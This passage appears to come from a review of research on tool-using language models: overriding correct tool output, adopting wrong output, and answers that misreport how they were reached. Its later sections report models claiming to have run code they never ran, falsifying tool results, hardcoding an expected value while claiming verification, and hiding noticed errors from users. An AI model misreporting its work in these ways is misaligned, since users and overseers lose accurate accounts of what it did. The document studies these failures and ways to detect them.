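The strength of the effect depends on the task as well as the model. *DERELAB* (2026) tested conversations in which new information changes the correct answer. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43.3 percent of the conversations that involved default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, but in only 5.1 percent of those about inherited properties.

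None of these four studies measures overrides of a tool. A more direct test would record a model's answer immediately before and after each call, as *ToolGate* (2026) does for models that work with images. Most calls in that study left the answer unchanged. An unchanged answer is an override only if it was wrong and the tool's output was right, so researchers could use the same records to count overrides once they had checked the outputs.

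### Rewards, instructions and unfamiliar text

Training with an outcome reward could also contribute, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model used a tool's result. But a model that discards a correct final result gets the answer wrong and loses the reward, so this training should discourage the behavior at least a little. Xu and colleagues tested only models trained by reinforcement learning, so their study has no comparison group trained without it.

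Experiments that vary the reward give this explanation little support so far. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. With an ordinary outcome reward, training reduced the harm from using the tool more reliably than it taught the models to fix errors they made without it. Adding a bonus for correct answers that included a tool call didn't change this pattern, but a model could earn the bonus while ignoring the call's result. A fairer test would reward a model for using correct tool results and rejecting wrong ones.

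A prompt's instructions can also encourage a model to override tool results. SimpleTIR's prompt describes program output as auxiliary and adds, "you can choose to believe or not believe it", so a SimpleTIR model is allowed to reject a correct result. Removing that instruction and counting the overrides again would show how much it affects them.

Finally, SimpleTIR found that program output can disrupt a model's writing because it looks unfamiliar. If this were a major cause of overrides, models should use the same output more when a person supplies it, but the available evidence suggests they use it less. Yang and colleagues gave six models wrong program output, and the models repeated it in 40.2 percent of cases when it came from a tool but in only 1.8 percent when it came from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call the tool, so the source of the output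 may not explain the whole gap.

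## Wrong results that models accept

A model adopts a tool's result when it uses that result in its final answer. Tools are called to supply correct results for the model to adopt, but a model can also adopt a wrong one, sometimes when it would have answered correctly without the tool.

### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) tested five models on 300 short problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), with a calculator's output already in the prompt. The output was correct in one condition. In the other, the researchers had changed a digit (25 to 21), added or removed digits (25 to 205) or reversed the sign (25 to −25). The table gives the percentage of right answers.

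| Model | No tool, immediate answer | No tool, best prompt | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.0 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 34.3 | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 62.0 | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. They were more likely to reject a result when more of its characters had changed, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less. They also rarely rejected errors in answers above a million.

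The comparison with the best prompt is a little unfair, because that prompt sometimes included worked examples and the broken-calculator prompt did not. With worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 got 87 percent right despite the broken calculator.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, made a fairer comparison by keeping the prompt and tool interface the same and changing only what the tool returned. In a small test on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83 percent of the problems with a correct calculator, 52 percent when the tool returned nothing useful and 14 percent when it returned wrong results. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, GPT-4o's answers scored 65.8 for word overlap with the reference answer when it had the right passages, 52.7 with no passages and 2.8 with passages from the wrong pages. In both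 tests, wrong results lowered the score much more than having no useful results did.

### Fourteen models and three unreliable tools

The largest study of this problem is *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), in which Yang and colleagues tested 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families. Each model used three tools, and the researchers altered what the tools returned:

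- For web search, another model rewrote the results of 418 factual questions to support a plausible wrong answer, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor.
- A sub-agent, meaning a second language model that summarises documents on request, returned summaries with one false main claim. One stated that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention.
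- For code, the software multiplied every number a program printed by a factor that stayed fixed for each of 300 arithmetic problems. The error was between 1 and 100 percent, upwards or downwards, and half of the problems also had their sign reversed. With an error of 20 percent, a correct output of 200 would become 240, 166.67, −240 or −166.67.

The table shows the average percentage of wrong tool results that the models accepted, first for all questions and then for only those they could answer without a tool. A model counts as able to answer a question without a tool if it got at least two of three unaided attempts right.

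| Tool | All questions | Questions answered correctly without a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The paper calls the last column the "override rate", the reverse of the sense used here.

Many of the questions concern facts that change, so favoring a search result over a model's memory can be reasonable, even when the result is wrong. But the models also adopted wrong results on 53.9 percent of the questions about unchanging facts that they could answer correctly without searching. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never orbited. Newer and larger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49 to 59 percent of the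 wrong search results, and 33 to 40 percent where they had answered correctly without searching.

For code, the share of wrong outputs that models adopted varied widely around the average. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4 percent, although both solved about 93 percent of the problems without a tool. The models adopted 14.7 percent of the wrong outputs with a reversed sign and 56.3 percent of those with the correct sign, so a reversed sign made errors easier to notice. They also adopted far more wrong logarithms (57.1 percent) than wrong sums (13.0 percent), which makes sense because sums are easier to check.

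Models accepted wrong results less often on word problems. On GSM-Hard, seven models accepted 21.4 percent of the wrong tool outputs for problems they had solved without the tool, even though none of these errors reversed the sign. The story in a word problem may help a model detect an impossible value, or lead it to work out more of the solution before it calls the tool.

Errors from two tools can also combine. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required finding a fact and then calculating with it. Accuracy was above 98 percent when both tools worked, but 20 to 26 percent when both returned wrong results.

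### The same numbers from a user

Six of the models adopted 40.2 percent of the wrong numbers when they came from the code tool but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied them. The source made little difference for search results and summaries. For example, the models adopted 75.4 percent of the wrong search results from the tool and 77.4 percent from the user.

The instructions may explain much of the gap for code. The prompt with the tool included the instruction "Use the tool to solve the problem". The standard prompt without a tool included "Solve the problem yourself", and the user condition probably kept that wording. If so, the models were largely following instructions in both cases. The search and summary prompts mentioned the tool but didn't instruct the model to use it, which would fit the absence of a gap there. However, the summary prompt without a tool also instructed the model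 to do the work itself. The gap may also have appeared only for code because a model can check a stated sum by working it out, but often can't check a news report.

### Errors that models notice but don't report

Many models seem to have detected a problem. Nearly all of them made more tool calls when the code tool returned wrong numbers than when it returned correct ones. Two Qwen models show their full reasoning. When Qwen3-30B-Thinking adopted a wrong output, its final reasoning mentioned a problem with the output 87.9 percent of the time and contained the correct value 73.0 percent of the time. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the figures were 96.0 and 64.2 percent. A model may mention the correct value without treating it as correct, so these figures don't prove that it recognized the right answer.

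The GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave such remarks out.

Users rarely learned of these doubts. Only 4.2 percent of the answers that used a wrong search result or code output included a warning that it might be unreliable. Muse Glimmer included a warning in about half of its answers that used a wrong search result. Without that model, the overall share was 1.5 percent. Qwen3-30B-Thinking used 633 wrong code outputs and didn't warn about any of them.

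### When accepting the result is reasonable

The code experiment was unusually hard for the models because the software altered every output. Suppose a model calculates 200 in its reasoning but its program returns 240. A second program that uses a different method would also return 240. Real interpreters almost never make the same arithmetic error in two different programs, so it would be sensible to conclude that the model had miscalculated.

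Rerunning the calculation therefore couldn't show whether the result was correct, but other calls could have exposed the fault. A program that prints the number 1 would have returned 1.2. A program that checks whether the result equals 200 and prints only "True" or "False" would have returned the correct answer, because the software altered only numbers.

Temporary faults do less damage than persistent ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a condition in which the first search result was misleading but later searches could return correct passages. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, much closer to its 44.8 with correct passages throughout than to its 22.3 with no correct passages.

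Models also defer to tools that make mistakes without any tampering. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models a neural network that predicts a scientific paper's field from its links to other papers. The 7-billion-parameter model matched the network's answer at least 97.6 percent of the time, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model only about 60 percent of the time. Here too, the prompt included an instruction to use the tool.

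Following the network was a sensible default because the network was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model alone. The model's mistake was to ignore evidence about when the network was likely to be wrong. The tool could also return a score that flagged doubtful predictions, but the model made only one call on 83 percent of the papers and never requested the score.

### Remedies and their costs

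Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. "Compare" told the model to check the return against its existing knowledge. If the two conflicted, "verify" told it to make one substantially different check, and "disclose" told it to report the conflict to the user. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of wrong returns the model adopted, and the second is its accuracy when the returns were correct.

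| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 / 94.2 | 39.0 / 68.1 | 40.2 / 99.8 |
| Compare | 67.6 / 90.9 | 29.3 / 63.7 | 31.2 / 100.0 |
| Verify | 70.0 / 94.2 | 35.2 / 69.9 | 30.4 / 99.9 |
| Disclose | 72.0 / 93.3 | 38.0 / 66.4 | 38.6 / 99.9 |

"Verify" offered the best balance because it lowered adoption of wrong outputs for all three tools with almost no downside. It also allowed the model to derive the result another way, so it could help with code even though every code output was wrong. But about half of the average improvement for code came from GPT-5.4-nano, whose adoption rate fell from 60.4 percent to 31.3 percent.

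When the search results were correct, "Compare" lowered accuracy mainly because of one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. The other five changed by less than one point. Qwen3-30B also received the altered results on far fewer questions than before, so it seems to have answered from memory more often.

Labels on the search results had a small effect. When the prompt told models to consider each result's stated reliability, they adopted 70.3 percent of the wrong results labelled "low" and 74.9 percent of those labelled "high". The named source hardly mattered. Models adopted 72.2 percent of the wrong results attributed to Reuters and 72.0 percent of those attributed to Reddit. The researchers labelled only wrong results, so it is unknown how much a "low" label would reduce the adoption of correct ones.

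Further training worked less well. The table gives the change in adoption of wrong search results, followed by the change in accuracy with correct ones, both in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good solutions | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Imitation, with examples of rejecting wrong returns | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
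| Preferring answers that reject wrong returns | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Preference training was the only method that lowered the adoption of wrong results in all three models, and the reduction was slight. The experiments were small, with at most 452 training questions, and the other two models imitated solutions generated by Qwen. On-policy distillation did even worse, cutting Gemma 4 12B's accuracy with correct results from 93.1 percent to between 58.6 and 73.0 percent and slightly raising its adoption of wrong ones.

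Probes on the models' activations could almost perfectly distinguish wrong code tool outputs that the models adopted from correct ones that they accepted. The researchers also tried steering, which changes the activations directly. They took the average difference between activations after wrong and correct outputs and added it while the model wrote its answer.

A small push reduced the share of wrong tool outputs that Qwen3-30B adopted from 58 to 45 percent and raised its accuracy with a faulty tool from 23 to 29 percent. The model still answered every problem correctly when the tool worked. With a push four times as strong, it adopted only 3 percent of the wrong outputs, but its accuracy with a working tool fell to 10 percent.

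In Gemma 4 31B, the small steering push reduced accuracy with a faulty tool from 17 to 7 percent, while a push in the opposite direction raised it to as much as 36 percent. The difference that the probes detect is therefore not simply one between trust and distrust.

### How models can make both mistakes

These results seem to contradict the audit by Xu and colleagues, which found models discarding correct program outputs, but the two studies examined different models in different situations. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen-based mathematics models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that had learned through reinforcement learning to run code, while Yang and colleagues tested general-purpose models from several developers.

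The conflicts also had different sources. In the audit, they arose naturally when a model's reasoning on a competition problem disagreed with its own program. The model has reason to doubt the output in such cases, because the program may well misstate the problem. In Yang and colleagues' main code test, the model had to find the value of a given expression, which left little to misstate. The error came from the interpreter, which a model has the least reason to doubt.

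How each study selected its cases matters at least as much. Xu and colleagues counted ignored outputs only among wrong answers. A model that accepted a correct output would have answered correctly, so those cases could not appear in the count. Yang and colleagues gave models wrong outputs, so their adoption rates can't show how often a model discards a correct one.

A single model could produce both results without favouring either source. In the earlier example, tool calls are right 95 percent of the time and the model's unaided reasoning is right 80 percent of the time. Out of 200 questions, the tool's answer and the model's own answer differ on 48. The tool alone is right on 38 of these, the model alone on 8, and neither on 2. The table shows what happens if the model follows the tool in none, a random half or all of these disagreements.

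| Disagreements in which the model follows the tool | Correct returns discarded | Wrong returns accepted in place of a right answer | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0 | 40 |
| Half | 19 | 4 | 25 |
| All | 0 | 8 | 10 |

A model that follows the tool half the time gives 25 wrong answers, and in 19 of them (76 percent) it rejected a correct tool result. An audit of its wrong answers would make it seem to rely on the tool too little. If researchers then gave it only wrong tool results that conflicted with its own, it would accept half of them and seem to rely on the tool too much.

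Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on conflicts between a tool's answer and the model's answer from memory. Each model failed in 40 to 42 percent of the conflicts where only the tool's answer was right, and in 39 to 44 percent of those where only the answer from memory was right. This is weak evidence because the tool answers may not have come from a real tool.

Differences between the prompts may partly explain both findings. SimpleTIR's prompt allows the model to reject the code output, while Yang and colleagues' prompt told models to use the tool. A model may also be more likely to keep an answer it has already worked out, whether or not it is right. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B adopted 19.2 percent of the wrong code outputs, compared with 37.9 percent for the ordinary version. But this explanation is incomplete, because the thinking models sometimes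 wrote down the correct value and still gave the wrong one.

### Trusting tools more or less

A general instruction to trust tools more makes a model accept more returns, both correct and wrong. In the table above, a model that follows the tool in all disagreements instead of half discards 19 fewer correct returns but accepts 8 wrong ones instead of 4. An instruction to trust tools less makes the model reject more of both.

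The better instruction depends on the problem. In the earlier case of confusing problems, where only 70 percent of tool calls give the right value, always following the tool would produce 60 wrong answers out of 200, and never following it would produce 40.

Sun and colleagues saw this trade-off when they showed models equal numbers of correct and wrong calculator results and asked them to accept or reject each one. Without a warning, most of the smaller models' errors came from accepting wrong results. When warned that the tool could be wrong, these models instead rejected many correct results. Xu and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell whether they always told models to trust their programs or always told them to reconsider.

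To reduce both errors, a model needs evidence about the particular result, but a simple rule for using that evidence may not be enough. Wang and Vemuri tested one such rule for predicting a paper's field. When the papers linked to it mostly shared one field, they replaced the network's prediction with a model's answer based on the linked papers' known fields. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent for papers linked mostly to others in their own field, but it fell for the rest, and overall accuracy dropped slightly, from 48.1 to 47.5 percent. The researchers estimated that the best rule using this signal and three similar ones would capture at most a third of the possible gain.

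Calculations often allow stronger checks. A model can substitute a solution back into the original equation or run the program on a case with a known answer. For a looked-up fact, it can search for a second, independent source. If the check fails, the model still needs a better answer. Zhang and colleagues found that rejecting misleading evidence helps only when the model's own answer is reliable. On a question the model can't answer alone, it is therefore better to tell the user that the result is in doubt.

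## Whether an answer reports truthfully how it was reached

An answer often says how the model reached it, for instance that the model ran a program. That statement can be false even when the answer is right. Three properties are easy to confuse. An answer is correct if it gives the value the question needs. It is justified if the steps and evidence it shows are enough to support it. Its account of how it was reached is true if the model did what the answer claims.

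Take the town from the earlier example, which used 4,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per resident. Each of these invented replies has only one of the three properties:

| Reply | What the model did | Correct | Justified | True account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4,500. I looked up both figures." | Made no call | Yes | No | No |
| "540 million ÷ 100,000 = 5,400. I looked up both figures." | Remembered an old population figure | No | Yes | No |
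| "About 5,000, but this is a guess." | Guessed | No | No | Yes |

The second reply counts as justified because 5,400 follows from the figures it shows, although one of them is out of date.

### Right answers without a derivation

In one competition problem, a "lame king" moves like a chess king but can't move straight up or down. It starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board, and the task is to find the most squares it can visit without repeating one. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a code interpreter, correctly answered 43. But the solution it wrote only refers to a "sharper" counting argument without giving it, and states that a suitable path exists and can be found, for instance, "by a backtracking computer search".

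The missing argument is that every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 squares in total, so the king can visit at most 22 squares in the odd columns, or 43 altogether. A complete solution would also include a path that visits 43 squares.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes tool-induced myopia, a failure in which a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute and leaves out the rest of the argument. The model does this even though it calls the tool properly and the code runs without errors. Using code for an exact calculation within a full derivation doesn't count as tool-induced myopia.

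To study it, they collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without code, and kept the rest for training and development. Besides accuracy, they used three measures of reasoning, which they applied only to solutions with a right final answer:

- For the win rate, GPT-5 compared a model's solutions with and without code. It scored each one for errors of logic, unsupported assumptions, unsuitable strategies and miscalculations, and picked the better one.
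- The miss rate is the number of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, divided by the number of steps in the reference. It can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route.
- The step score comes from a process reward model, a network trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to judge whether each step is right.

The table gives the results in percent. Arrows run from the version without code to the version with it.

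| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Comparisons won with code | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
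| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, accuracy improved with code while all three measures of reasoning got worse, but the differences in reasoning are modest and two models are exceptions. In GPT-5's comparisons of solutions with and without code, Claude Opus 4's solutions with code clearly won, and o4-mini's won very narrowly. These two models also improved most in accuracy. The other five gained at most 4.4 points, and their solutions without code won the comparisons.

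The measures also conflict. Claude Opus 4 had the highest win rate with code but the largest fall in its step score. The step score is doubtful in any case, because it ranks GPT-4.1 mini far above GPT-5, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that the kind of network that produces it judges long reasoning poorly. Part of the decline may also arise because Claude Opus 4 solved more problems with code than without, so its miss rate and step score with code probably cover harder problems.

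The gap in reasoning generally widened as models made more tool calls. Problem difficulty could also explain some of this, since harder problems tend to need more calls and have longer solutions with more steps to leave out.

Two of the researchers also read 70 suspicious solutions, ten from each model. All had right answers, but GPT-5 had preferred the version without code, the process reward model had flagged errors, and many reference steps were missing. The two readers found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the solutions (54.3 percent). Weaker models' solutions often showed this in phrases such as "one numerically finds", whereas GPT-5 tended to replace derivations with code results without mentioning it.

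### When a search is enough

The main objection to tool-induced myopia is that a numerical search is a legitimate method if the user wants only the answer. An engineer who needs the minimum of a function may not need a proof. Calling a correct answer a hallucination because it lacks a proof also uses the word too broadly, especially if the model states plainly that it searched.

A search can even be a proof if it covers every case. Another problem in the study is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a program that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers in each set, up to some limit on their size. The program found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini concluded that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others.

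That conclusion is right, but the program alone can't establish it, because there are infinitely many sets to check. One inequality closes the gap. If the smallest number is n, the largest possible product of a pair is (n + 4)(n + 5), while the other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). A solution therefore requires

n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0

which holds only for n up to 6. With this limit, a program that checks six sets of numbers proves the result. Gemini's search was sound as far as it went, and its solution lacked only the reason why it could stop there.

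Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints." The resulting solutions won 52.7 percent of comparisons with the model's ordinary solutions using code, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. The second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of solutions to favor one in each pair over the other. The model wrote the preferred solutions with the added sentence in its prompt. To create the rejected ones, it rewrote a passage to skip steps and rely on the code's output, without changing the results.

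The trained model won 58.2 percent of the comparisons, and its miss rate fell from 49.9 to 46.6 percent. Its accuracy rose by only about 0.6 percentage points, to 27.6 percent, and its step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3.

The training may have changed the model's wording as much as its reasoning. The instructions for the rejected solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model could learn just to avoid such phrases. It could then find an answer by searching and present it as derived. The solution would look better justified but describe less truthfully how the answer was reached. The experiment didn't test for this.

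### Verdicts attributed to a solver

The legal study *Know Your Limits* (June 2026) looked for this kind of false account. Five models received clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and had to decide whether a claim followed from each clause, contradicted it, or did neither. The models translated each case into logic and were then prompted to reach a verdict by running the solver. The researchers separately ran the models' code in Z3.

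The models often reported that a claim followed or was contradicted when Z3 found it undetermined. The paper calls this scope laundering, because it presents an informal judgement as the result of a formal proof. The rate ranged from 15.3 percent of cases for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding cases with invalid code reduced Qwen's rate to 28.6 percent.

The difference between judgement and proof can be subtle. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Most readers would probably say this forbids using it for purposes not stated in the agreement, but the clause doesn't establish that the agreement states the purpose, so the strict answer is "undetermined".

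The study's figures also show that a more accurate answer can come with a false account of how it was reached. The table lists, in percent, how often the models' own verdicts and Z3's were correct, and how often the code was still invalid after three rounds of repair.

| Model | Model's verdict right | Z3's verdict right | Code still invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
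| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

"Invalid" covers missing code, code that didn't run and formulas that contradicted each other. The paper's text also gives a code error rate of about 25.5 percent for Claude, but its table defines that figure as the share of wrong verdicts, which fits the accuracy of 74.5 percent.

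All five models' own verdicts were right more often than the verdicts Z3 reached from the models' formulas. Someone who only wants the verdict most likely to be right might therefore prefer the model's own. But a lawyer who reads that a solver confirmed that verdict would expect a proof from the stated premises, and no such proof exists.

The scope laundering rates are a less clear measure of dishonesty. They seem to count disagreements with Z3 rather than explicit false statements, and a model that replies only "entailment" hasn't clearly claimed to have run anything. The paper also describes no solver that the models could call when they gave their verdicts, so the prompt may have asked for something they couldn't do.

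### Claims to have run code

Models sometimes explicitly make false statements about how they reached an answer. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python, although it had no code tool in the tests. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied over the result. In another, it presented a number as prime and said it had tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model said it had made a copying mistake.

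Transluce offered several possible explanations. Like other language models, o3 can produce plausible but false text, and training on human ratings may reward confident answers. Other explanations are specific to reasoning models. Rewarding only outcomes gives a model no credit for admitting that it can't solve a problem, and a model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may still write as if it had one when it doesn't. The software also discarded o3's reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record of that reasoning and could only produce a plausible account.

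Later work gives some indirect support to the reward-based explanation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints, or saved versions, from an o3 training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the roles were reversed.

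The researchers then gave the copies tasks in which they had an incentive to break a promise about a restricted tool or to falsify a report. The two copies of an early checkpoint behaved similarly, but the honesty of a late checkpoint's copies depended much more on what they believed the grader rewarded. This suggests that the training made the model's honesty more conditional on reward, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model falsely claimed to have run code.

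A missing tool or discarded reasoning can't explain every false account. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to factor 6,340,427 by a set procedure. In their printed example, a summary of the model's reasoning shows it skipping steps, noticing that it had broken the instructions, and deciding to tell the user that it had followed them. They chose this example because it is unusually blatant, but they report that the model frequently gave this assurance. The model nearly always concluded that the number was prime, although it equals 1,861 × 3,407.

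Developers' documents describe similar behaviour in newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. In a passage Jayjader quotes on an online forum, the company blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and says this "calculator hacking" made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which the financial site Upstox quotes, describes the model sometimes "falsifying the results of tools that fail or produce unexpected responses" in difficult tasks.

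In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports no calculator hacking and about 30 percent fewer misrepresentations of completed work than with GPT-5.5. This estimate comes from having the new model continue real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also reports cases in which the model fabricated research results during internal coding work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two more direct tests. One counts misleading statements about coding work, including false reports of completed actions, tool access and checks. The other gives the model a question that needs a search when the search tool is broken, and counts replies that don't admit the search failed. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was four times Astra's in the first test and ten times Astra's in the second. Astra is evidently more truthful on these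 tasks. However, OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions against it, so the tests don't show how often users receive false accounts.

### Logs, formulations and reruns

A reader can check a model's account of how it reached an answer against an execution log, which records every tool call and its result. The log has to come from the software that runs the tools, because a model can write text that merely looks like program output. If a complete log contains no call that ran code, a claim to have run code is false.

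A log with too little detail can mislead. An entry that recorded only that the model used its browser would seem to confirm GPT-5.1's pretended searches, whereas the text of the call would show a calculation. A log also doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the tool's output. In the distance problem, a log would show that the program returned 17, although the model answered 18. Even when the output and the answer match, the model may have settled on the answer before it made the call.

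The formulation lets a reader check what the tool actually worked out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 document contains a case where this was essential. The model changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation. After a challenge, it found that its script had simply assigned the expected value to the result. An invented script of this kind, for the integral of 4x² from 1 to 3, would be:

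```python
integral = 104 / 3
print(integral)
```

The log would show that the program ran successfully, and the value it printed, about 34.67, is correct. A reader would have to read the code to find out that the program never calculated an integral. But reading the formulation doesn't show whether the model ran it, and a reader can miss a dropped condition just as a model can.

Rerunning the formulation shows whether it produces the reported result. In the legal study, this exposed verdicts that Z3's output didn't support. But a matching rerun doesn't prove that the model ran the code earlier, since the model could have predicted the output correctly. A rerun also repeats any error in the formulation, and the script above would print the same value every time.

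Rerunning a tool call can give a different result even if the answer described the original call truthfully. The program may use random numbers or another version of a library, and a web search can return different pages a day later. For lookups, a saved copy of the page is therefore better evidence than a new search.

A reader can sometimes check an answer without relying on the account of how it was reached. For example, multiplying 1,861 by 3,407 proves that 6,340,427 isn't prime, however the factors were found. To check a bare claim that a number is prime, the reader has to run a separate test.
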